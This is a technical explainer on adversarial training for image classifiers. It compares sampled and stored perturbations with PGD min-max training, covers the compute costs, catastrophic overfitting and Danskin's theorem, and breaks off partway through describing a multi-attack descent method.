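# Choosing Training Examples in Adversarial Training: Sampled Data or Loss-Maximising Attacks

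## How a model's training examples can be chosen

Adversarial training methods aim to make machine-learning models reliable on inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause a mistake. Ordinary training fits a model to examples from a dataset, while these methods add altered examples or use only those, each paired with its correct answer. The methods differ in where the altered examples come from. Some draw them from a fixed source, such as random noise or a file of previously made attacks. Others search before every update for the input that the current model handles worst, then train on it. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, and the basic vocabulary comes from that work.

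### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label y from a fixed list. In a neural network, the label depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written θ. The network computes a probability for every label and returns the most probable one. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on an input x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows as the probability falls.

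Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss. Ideally, developers would minimise the average loss over D, the distribution of inputs the model might receive. They don't have access to D, so they minimise the average over a finite sample from it, the training set. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In practice, they repeatedly draw a small batch of examples, compute the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and move θ a little that way.

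ERM gives accurate classifiers that are easy to fool. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the classifier gets it wrong. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) repeats a standard example, in which a vision system reads a slightly altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early cases to work on spam filters in 2004, before modern neural networks.

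Training or testing against slight changes requires an exact definition of "slight", so researchers fix a perturbation set S, the set of changes δ that an attacker may add to an input. For images, S usually contains every change that alters no pixel value by more than a radius ε. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Other sets limit the overall Euclidean size of the change, or the number of pixels it alters. All of these sets are imperfect approximations of what a person would notice. A small rotation, for example, looks harmless but falls outside the usual set because it changes many pixel values by a lot.

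Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when a stated attack alters the inputs within the perturbation set. The gap between them can be large. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a large network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Accuracy fell to 3.5% when they attacked the network with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that takes several small steps to increase the loss and returns to the perturbation set after each.

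### What the attacker knows, and how hard the test is

Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can compute how the loss responds to every pixel. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, but can still build adversarial examples against a substitute model and try them on the target. This method, called transfer, often succeeds because different models tend to make related mistakes.

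Mądry and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network, this time on PGD attacks, and its accuracy under attack depended heavily on the attacker's access to it. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%. Seven steps of PGD with full access reduced this to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy. It was 86.0% when the attack was computed on a copy with only ordinary training, so someone who tested the network only this way would think it almost invulnerable.

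An attack searches for inputs that a network gets wrong, and it can miss ones that exist. Measured robust accuracy can therefore overstate the true worst-case accuracy but never understate it on the same test inputs, and a weaker search overstates it more. Even an attack with full access to the network can be a weak search. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined a network that had trained against one-step attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A one-step attack with full access caused errors on 26.6% of test images, while the same kind of attack computed on a different, undefended network caused errors on 36.3%. The attack with full access did worse because training had left the loss sharply curved close to each image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to where the loss was high. Training had made the network harder to attack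 by that method without making it equally hard to fool, an effect usually called gradient masking.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found further ways for PGD to fail. Its step size is fixed, and a badly chosen step stalls the search. Cross-entropy is also unreliable when the network is very confident, because the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack without a direction to move in. Croce and Hein showed this by dividing one CIFAR-10 model's raw scores by a constant, which made PGD far more effective without changing any of the model's decisions.

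Their remedy was AutoAttack, now the usual strong test of image models. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

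AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 published models without random components, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. One defence on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, fell from a reported 64.25% to zero, and one on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.7% to 36.45%. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

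AutoAttack has since become the standard test for defences. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to score more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. Because a fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one defence, NIST wants developers to also use adaptive attacks, which are tuned to the defence being tested.

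### From fixed data to fresh attacks

The choice of training examples can depend on the current model not at all, completely, or to several degrees in between. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) doesn't depend on the model at all. It uses the data as drawn, so the same photograph appears in the same form whatever the model has learned so far.

A slightly different method changes each drawn example at random, such as by shifting, cropping or mirroring it, or by adding noise. The changes come from a distribution that is chosen in advance and stays the same as the model improves. *PRBench*, a benchmark by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), includes training with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. The natural target of such methods is probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random change. This is less strict than robust accuracy. If one random change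 in a thousand causes an error on an input, that input scores 99.9% for probabilistic robustness, but it counts as a failure for robust accuracy if the attack finds the bad change.

Stored attacks are computed against a model other than the one being trained. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) trained a model by ERM, froze it, generated ten PGD copies of the dataset against it, and trained a new model on the clean data and the copies together. For the new model, those attacks were simply more data. Tramèr and colleagues used attacks from other, frozen models because the model in training cannot weaken them, so the gradient masking described above does not help it on those examples. Their method also mixes in attacks on the model in training.

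The current model begins to affect which examples are chosen when the procedure tries a few random changes and keeps the one with the highest loss. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, did this with rotations and small shifts. Each time an image came up, they sampled ten random transformations of it and trained on the one with the highest loss. The method is ordinary random augmentation with one sample and approaches an exhaustive search as the number of samples grows. They stopped at ten because an exhaustive search over their grid meant trying 775 combinations per image (five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles), while ten samples made training only about six times slower. They sampled rather than using gradient searches such as PGD because those searches, which work well for pixel changes, kept getting stuck at local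 maxima of the loss when the change was a rotation.

The paper's best ImageNet model had 56% accuracy against the strongest attack, compared with 34% for a network trained with random rotations and shifts. Some of that gain may not come from the choice of training examples, because the paper also tried a majority vote over several random versions of each image at test time.

At the far end, the procedure generates a fresh attack before each update. It searches the perturbation set for the change that gives the current model the highest loss, usually with PGD, and trains on the result. This search is the inner maximisation, and training on its output is min-max selection, because the model minimises the loss that the search has maximised. The search is repeated after each update because the previous result may no longer be the worst case for the updated model. *Recent Advances in Adversarial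 Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea from a 2014 paper that mixed adversarial and clean examples, through a min-max formulation in 2015, to the PGD version of Mądry and colleagues, which became the standard.

The standard procedure attacks every drawn example, but it is also possible to attack only some of them. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, reduce the searching for attacks by attacking only part of each batch and training on the rest unaltered. They pick either the examples closest to the boundary between two labels or those whose gradients point the same way as the gradient of the whole batch. *Adversarial training with informed data selection* (2023) instead generates the attacks first and then reduces the updating by training the model only on the part of the batch with the highest error.

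### What happens after the draw

It would be easy to conclude that min-max training replaces sampling with search. It does not. Written side by side, with E for the average over examples (x, y) drawn from D, the objectives are:

- data as drawn: minimise over θ the value of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]
- random changes: minimise over θ the value of E[ average over random δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
- min-max selection: minimise over θ the value of E[ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

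All three approaches average the loss over examples drawn from the dataset, and they differ only in what they do after the draw. The maximum in a min-max procedure ranges over changes to an image, not over which image is chosen, so the procedure draws its starting images exactly as ERM does. It often adds further random sampling. Mądry and colleagues, for example, applied random crops and flips to their CIFAR-10 images and started each PGD search from a random point in the perturbation set.

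*Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives a general training algorithm that takes an example from the (possibly enlarged) dataset, picks a starting perturbation, runs an attack, and updates the model on the result. The algorithm specifies the model under attack separately from the model in training, so the attacks can target either the current model or a frozen one.

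"Directly sampled" is a descriptive label, not a settled term, for an example that the procedure takes unchanged from a dataset, a fixed noise distribution or a store of old attacks, without searching against the current model. The closest published wording is probably that of Zhang and colleagues, who contrast training on "optimized" adversarial examples with training on randomly sampled perturbations, but their contrast leaves out stored attacks. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* uses "static" for those, in contrast to "on-the-fly". Stored attacks are harder to classify because a search produced them, but they belong with sampled data because that search ends before training begins and does not respond to what the model learns afterwards.

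In practice, direct sampling and min-max selection differ in how much computation they need, how well they adapt to the model, and how accurate the trained model is. Min-max selection has to search for an attack before every update, while a stored example needs no further computation once it has been made. The search also adapts as the model's weaknesses change, whereas a fixed source keeps supplying the same examples after the model has learned to handle them. Both clean and robust accuracy have to be compared, because a method can raise one while lowering the other.

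## The training procedures step by step and what each costs

All of these procedures finish with the same update. It moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient, written ∇θ L, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The learning rate η sets the distance:

θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

The procedures differ in how they obtain δ, the change to the input, and this step accounts for almost all of the difference in compute. A convenient unit of compute is the forward-backward pass, which runs one example forward through the network to get the loss and then backward to get the gradient.

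### Training without a gradient search

Ordinary training sets δ to zero, so each example needs one pass. Training with random noise or stored attacks also needs one pass per example, and drawing random numbers or reading a file adds almost no time compared with running a network.

A developer makes the stored images once, before training. If training uses each image 100 times, ordinary training takes 100 passes per image. Making ten stored versions of each image with a ten-step attack takes another 100 passes, and training the model that the attacks target may take 100 more, for a total of 300. Running a new ten-step attack every time an image is used requires 1,100 passes in total. The gap widens if the developer trains several models, since each new model can reuse the stored images.

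Choosing the worst of k random changes to train on requires only the loss of each, which takes k forward passes and no backward passes. A backward pass takes at least as long as a forward pass, so ten trials add at most the equivalent of five full passes (forward and backward) to the one in an ordinary training step. This is consistent with the roughly sixfold slowdown Engstrom and colleagues reported with ten samples.

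### FGSM and PGD

A backward pass can also compute ∇x L, which gives the response of the loss to each pixel instead of each parameter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, uses it once:

δ = ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves by the full ε, including pixels that barely affect the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM would find the true worst case if the gradient were the same everywhere in the perturbation set. Training on FGSM attacks takes two passes per example, one to get the pixel gradient and one to update the parameters.

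Mądry and colleagues treated FGSM as a rough one-step solution to the inner maximisation in the min-max objective set out earlier. Their preferred solver, PGD, starts from a random change δ₀ in the perturbation set S and repeats the following step K times:

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇x L(θ, x + δₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces any change outside S with the nearest change inside it. With a per-pixel limit, projection clips each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε equal to 8. If a pixel has moved by 7 and the next step would take it to 9, the projection brings it back to 8. In practice, the procedure also keeps the altered pixel within the valid range of brightness values. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so, unlike FGSM, it can adjust to curvature in the loss.

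PGD does not guarantee finding the maximum, and no known efficient method does. To check how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at very different changes to the image, but the losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that other gradient-based searches would not do much better, although it can't rule out a rare, much worse point. During training they ran only one search per image in each batch, because the same image would come up again with a new random start.

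Updating the model on the attacked image might not reduce the maximum loss, because the worst change to the image shifts as the parameters change. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that for a smooth loss, the parameter gradient at the exact maximum gives a direction in which the maximum itself falls. Neural networks do not meet these conditions, because their losses have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. The support for this update is therefore partly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked images fell steadily throughout training.

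### TRADES

PGD training as described above updates the model only on attacked images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss called TRADES that also includes the clean image. They began by splitting the errors under attack into two groups. Either the model already gets the unaltered input wrong, or it gets the input right but the boundary between two labels lies within reach of the attacker. TRADES has a term for each:

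minimise over θ the value of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · maximum over δ in S of KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p(x) ) ]

In this formula, p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises the largest change in the prediction that an attacker could cause, whether or not the prediction was correct. The original paper derives the loss for two classes, with a parameter λ that has the opposite effect to β. The version above, for any number of classes, appears in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020).

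A larger β puts more weight on stable predictions and less on clean accuracy, so developers can choose the balance. The inner search is PGD again, but it maximises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy and doesn't use the correct label. It has to start slightly away from the clean image because at δ = 0 the two predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

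### Counting the passes

| Procedure | How it obtains δ | Forward-backward passes per example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | sets it to zero | 1 |
| Random noise | one random draw | 1 |
| Stored attacks | reads it from a file | 1, after a one-off K per stored image |
| Worst of k random changes | keeps the draw with the highest loss | 1, plus k forward passes |
| FGSM | one gradient step | 2 |
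| PGD | K gradient steps | K + 1, or 11 when K is 10 |
| TRADES | K gradient steps on the divergence | about K + 2 |

TRADES takes slightly more compute than PGD because its final update needs the network's output on both the clean and the attacked image. Attacking only part of each batch, as Ye and colleagues do, lowers the average count. The table applies to images, where a search can change pixel values by small amounts. Searches over text take different amounts of compute because words do not change in small steps.

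Measured training times roughly follow these counts. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, estimate that K-step PGD training takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. For a large CIFAR-10 network, they report 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training, which is about seven times as long rather than the predicted eight.

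### Reusing gradients: "free" adversarial training

The backward pass that updates the parameters can produce the pixel gradient as well, at almost no extra cost. PGD training computes the two separately. Shafahi and colleagues proposed to get both from the same pass, in a method they called "free" adversarial training:

1. Run the batch forward and backward once, with the current change δ added to the images.
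2. Use the parameter gradient to move θ so that the loss falls.
3. Use the pixel gradient to move δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the result to the perturbation set.
4. Repeat on the same batch m times, then go to the next batch and start from the δ left over from the previous one.

The repetition is necessary because each pass advances the attack by only one step. To keep the total computation constant, the method divides the number of epochs (full runs through the training set) by m. The attack is always slightly out of date because step 3 uses a gradient computed before the parameters were updated.

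With m equal to 8, free training took 785 minutes on CIFAR-10, almost the same time as ordinary training. The model reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the model trained with seven-step PGD. With m equal to 2, the training attack was much weaker, and robust accuracy was only 33.9%. On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues trained a model with 40% accuracy under PGD in two days on four graphics processors (GPUs). Two earlier projects had used 53 and 128 GPUs.

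### Single-step training with a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because its attacks did not start from the clean image. They went back to FGSM but started it from a random δ drawn from the whole perturbation set. Their procedure then takes a single step of size 1.25ε, clips the result and updates the model. Each example requires two passes, twice as many as in free training, but the model needs far fewer epochs.

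Using a single-step attack, Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. Earlier papers had reported about 10 hours for free training and 80 hours for PGD. Most of that gap came from the faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic that Wong and colleagues had also adopted. When they gave the other methods the same improvements, PGD and free training each reached 45% in about 17 minutes. The single-step attack itself therefore made training a little under three times faster.

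In their timings, one epoch took 13.1 seconds with free training, 25.4 with FGSM and 104.9 with seven-step PGD. That is a ratio of 1 to 1.9 to 8.0, close to the 1 to 2 to 8 expected from the pass counts.

PGD still had higher robust accuracy when both methods trained for longer. With the same speed improvements, it reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the best single-step version reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. On ImageNet, with ε equal to 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, single-step training took 12 hours and free training took 52. Robust accuracy was about 43% for both, but free training had higher clean accuracy, at 64.4% against 60.9%.

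FGSM is a weak attack, so Wong and colleagues checked whether these models had only learned to mask their gradients. They computed exact worst-case accuracy for small MNIST networks. At a radius of 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, it was 96.8% for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD. This rules out gradient masking for small networks on an easy dataset, but exact methods could not handle the larger networks.

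### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training sometimes fails completely. Mądry and colleagues saw this in 2017, when a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM attacks correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked images but 0.0% of PGD-attacked ones. Wong and colleagues found that the failure happens suddenly and named it catastrophic overfitting. The model first becomes moderately robust, then within an epoch or two its accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to zero, even on the training images.

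In a second problem with a similar name, robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images declines gradually as training continues. It also occurs in multi-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that the two problems need separate remedies. One of their methods prevented the sudden collapse but still lost a little robustness in longer runs.

In one of their CIFAR-10 runs with ε = 8, the collapse happened around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also tracked gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the pixel gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

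This is an extreme case of the gradient masking described earlier. Once the loss curves sharply near an image, the FGSM step produces a harmless image, so the inner maximisation no longer works. The outer minimisation continues, but training on harmless images does not restore the model's robustness.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed model with FGSM steps of different sizes and found that its apparent robustness was narrow. Accuracy was high for some sizes, such as 6, but dropped sharply for others, such as 2. The model had learned to handle changes of roughly the size used in training, but smaller changes in the same direction still caused errors.

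The collapse can happen even in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single layer of four filters, each responding to a small local pattern. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified tiny amounts of noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a comparable filter in deep networks.

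Wong and colleagues thought that the random start prevented collapse by making the attacks more varied. Two experiments by Andriushchenko and Flammarion count against that explanation. They forced PGD to move every pixel by exactly plus or minus ε, which removed most of the variety, and robust accuracy stayed at about 50%. They also ran FGSM with no randomness but with a step of 7 instead of 8. With early stopping, it reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start. A random start followed by clipping makes the change smaller on average, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate for smaller changes. The random start only raised the largest workable ε from 6 to 9, and at 10 robust accuracy was zero. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, at larger values of ε.

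Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss when gradient alignment is low. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32. But computing the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM and removed much of the time saving.

### How far the problem is solved

By late 2026, researchers had methods that usually avoided the collapse on standard image datasets at the usual ε, but these methods can still fail on unfamiliar data.

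*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) provides the best evidence for the first point. It compares more than twenty methods using the same networks, schedules and data, with three training runs for each method. Some of the results are below. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, and both robust accuracies are measured under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 training time | Tiny-ImageNet robust accuracy |
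|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s | 17.0% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s | 19.8% |
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s | 14.9% |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 s | 16.3% |
| Free training | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 s | 13.5% |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 s | 17.9% |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 s | 10.2% |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 s | 19.9% |

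Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters during training and uses it as the final model. The single-step methods in the benchmark also use it, so the fair comparison for them is the second row, PGD with averaging. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD, but they beat it by large margins only when PGD doesn't use averaging. The best of them roughly tie with averaged PGD, which is still a good result because they take well under half the training time. Plain FGSM's robust accuracy is above zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each model that did best against PGD on held-out images, usually one from before the collapse.

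LIET, which removes label information from the attack, performs well on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, matches LIET on CIFAR-10 but reaches only about half its robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. Some methods also vary a lot between runs. ELLE, which encourages the loss to change linearly near each image, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points.

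Another group of methods saves computation by reusing earlier attacks. Zhao and colleagues describe versions that start each single-step attack from the change found for the same image in the previous epoch, so the search makes progress over many epochs. FGSM-PGI, one such method, reached 49.9% on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark. However, it needed 18.6 gigabytes of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 for FGSM with a random start.

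Results on less familiar data are worse. Two single-step methods, N-FGSM, which uses larger random starts, and AAER, which penalises attacks that lower the loss, avoid collapse on common benchmarks. But when Teymourian and colleagues tested them on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, using the best settings from the original papers, both had a robust accuracy of 1.9% under AutoAttack. When the researchers searched for better settings for the earlier methods, they either found none that worked on PathMNIST or found ones that did much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

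Their method, SORA, reached 35.5% on PathMNIST. It adjusts the size of the attack step to the shape of the loss. Single-step training already computes a pixel gradient before the attack step, and the model update can supply another after it. If the two gradients agree, the loss is nearly linear and SORA allows a large step. If they disagree, it allows a smaller one. To avoid an extra pass, SORA estimates this agreement from previous batches. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the allowed size. Removing the step-size rule cut accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 17.2%. On CIFAR-10 the rule nearly always chose the largest allowed step, so its value would hardly have shown up in tests on common benchmarks.

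A drop in agreement between the two gradients also works as an early warning. In one FGSM run, agreement began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. That is enough time for an automatic response, but far too short for anyone who checks the model once per epoch.

Researchers still explain the collapse in several ways. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the model almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a model learns to respond to a planted pattern, with the single-step perturbation acting as the pattern. These accounts are compatible with sharp curvature of the loss, but none of them lets a developer predict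 before training whether a particular run will collapse.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of the collapse. Pan retrained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and saved its parameters every 100 batches, along with their running average. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged parameters kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout. Pan then measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Since the loss barely changes along this path, training does little to move the parameters back.

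Pan therefore measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images after each epoch, and resets the parameters to their running average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. Pan applied this to a single-step method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, level with averaged PGD at about half the training time. The reset can fail if it comes too late. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final robust accuracy of 50.6%, but a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, after the average had started to deteriorate, and the run ended at 7.9%.

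The evidence for the reset is thin, as Pan acknowledges. It was triggered in only one of the four runs, and four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. One run without the reset also lost its robustness on test images while its held-out accuracy under PGD stayed high, so the check that triggers the reset would have missed the loss.

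## Theory: averaging over perturbations against taking the worst one

Training on random perturbations minimises the average loss over the perturbation set, while min-max selection minimises the highest loss in it. If an attacker could change only one or two input values, a few random draws would usually land close to the worst point. An attack on an image can change thousands of values, and the average loss is then a very poor guide to the maximum.

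### A linear example with 3,072 inputs

A 32×32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Suppose a linear model with every weight equal to 1 adds them up and picks one of two labels depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, the worst change moves every value by ε in the same direction, which shifts the total by 3,072ε.

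If we draw each change independently and uniformly at random between −ε and ε, most of the changes cancel out. Each has variance ε²/3, and the variances of independent changes add, so the shift in the score has variance 3,072ε²/3 = 1,024ε² and standard deviation 32ε. The worst case is therefore 96 standard deviations from the mean. Fewer than one draw in 10²¹ would shift the score in the harmful direction by even a tenth of the maximum.

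Keeping the worst of several draws barely helps. The worst of ten reaches about 49ε on average, or 1.6% of the maximum, and the worst of a million reaches about 5%.

With the usual ε of 8/255 (for pixel values between 0 and 1), random noise shifts the score with a standard deviation of about 1, while the worst perturbation shifts it by about 96. Suppose the model classifies an image correctly, with a score 10 above the threshold. Random noise would have to shift the score by ten standard deviations to change the label. An attacker only has to lower each pixel value by 10/3,072, which is less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.00005 on the clean image, 0.00007 on average under noise and 86 under the worst perturbation. Training on noise would therefore hardly adjust the model for this image, even though a tiny attack can change its label.

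### What carries over to neural networks

For any linear model, the worst shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the standard deviation of the shift under uniform noise is ε/√3 times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The ratio of the worst shift to the standard deviation is largest when all the weights are equal. It is 96 for 3,072 equal weights, but 17 if only 100 of them are non-zero and those are equal. The ratio can be higher for larger images, up to 672 for a 224×224 colour photograph.

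Mądry and colleagues observed that for small ε, a neural network's loss is often close to linear around an image. The pixel gradient then takes the place of the weights, and the same arithmetic holds approximately. For larger changes, the loss is no longer close to linear and no fixed ratio applies.

Their restarted PGD searches also showed that there are many high-loss points. These were about as far apart as two random points in the perturbation set, at angles close to 90°, and the loss all along the line between two of them stayed well above the loss at a random point. The linear example shows how such points can be numerous but nearly impossible to hit by chance. Moving 60% of the pixel values by ε in the harmful direction and the other 40% by ε in the opposite direction shifts the score by 614ε, or 19 standard deviations of the noise. There are a vast number of such changes, and two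 picked at random are about 88° apart.

Some kinds of sampling can still find strong attacks. The random rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used depend on only three numbers, so the worst of ten draws can come close to the true worst case. Random search can also work on pixels if it keeps each change that raises the loss, as Square Attack does. In the linear example, changing one pixel value at a time in this way would find the exact maximum in a few thousand tries.

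Nor does the example show that training on noise is useless, because it describes noise as an attack on a fixed model and training changes the model. For a linear model, the effect of each objective on the weights is easy to write down. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the score clears the threshold on the correct side, and let ℓ(m) be the loss at that margin:

- random noise: approximately ℓ(m) + (ε²/6) · ℓ″(m) · Σ wᵢ²
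- min-max selection: ℓ(m − ε · Σ |wᵢ|)

The noise term discourages large weights, but this effect weakens once the model is confident, because the curvature of the loss, ℓ″(m), is then close to zero. Min-max selection subtracts the full worst-case shift however confident the model is.

### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem, which came up briefly in the previous section, dates from the 1960s. It explains when training can treat the worst change as fixed while it updates the parameters. For one example, define the robust loss as

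φ(θ) = maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

If L is smooth in θ and only one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, the gradient of φ is ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed.

For example, for a given θ, the loss 2θδ − δ² is highest at δ = θ, where it equals θ². At θ = 3, the slope of θ² is 6. Differentiating 2θδ − δ² with respect to θ while holding δ at 3 also gives 6. The worst perturbation changes with θ, but this doesn't affect the slope because the loss is flat in δ at its maximum.

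If several changes δ* tie for the maximum, the theorem gives the slope of φ in any direction h as the largest value of h · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y) among them.

From this, Mądry and colleagues derived the corollary given in the previous section, that a small step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the robust loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. They also argued that kinks and inexact searches should do little harm. Training is very unlikely to hit a kink exactly. If PGD finds only a local maximum, the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which that maximum is the highest point, so the step lowers the loss at the attack PGD found.

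*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that, for losses with kinks, an inexact search can stall training because it can stop at a point short of the maximum where the gradient is zero. This is a reason to prefer a strong inner search.

### When several attacks tie

The corollary is correct when there is a single worst change, but it can fail when there are several. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the update raises the robust loss at any learning rate. Cevher, a co-author, gives a very short version in the lecture slides *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*. The model has one parameter θ, the loss is θδ, and δ can be anything from −1 to 1, so the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss, so all of them are maximisers. If the search returns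 δ = 1, the gradient is 1, the update makes θ negative, and |θ| goes up.

The mistake is in the last step of the corollary's proof. Mądry and colleagues showed that moving along the gradient raises the robust loss, and concluded that moving the opposite way lowers it. That is true of a smooth function, but |θ| increases in both directions from its kink at θ = 0.

In this version θ = 0 is already the best possible value, so no update could have helped. Adding a second parameter shows that the problem can also occur when a better update exists. Let the loss be b + 3aδ, which makes the robust loss b + 3|a|, and start at a = b = 0, where δ = 1 and δ = −1 give the same loss. At δ = 1 the gradient with respect to (a, b) is (3, 1), so a step with learning rate η gives a = −3η and b = −η. The robust loss rises from 0 to 8η, whereas lowering b alone by η would have reduced it by η. For an image model,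 this would mean that two attacks on a photograph do equal damage, and training against one makes the other more effective.

Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses several attacks at once:

1. Find M loss-maximising changes for each image instead of one.
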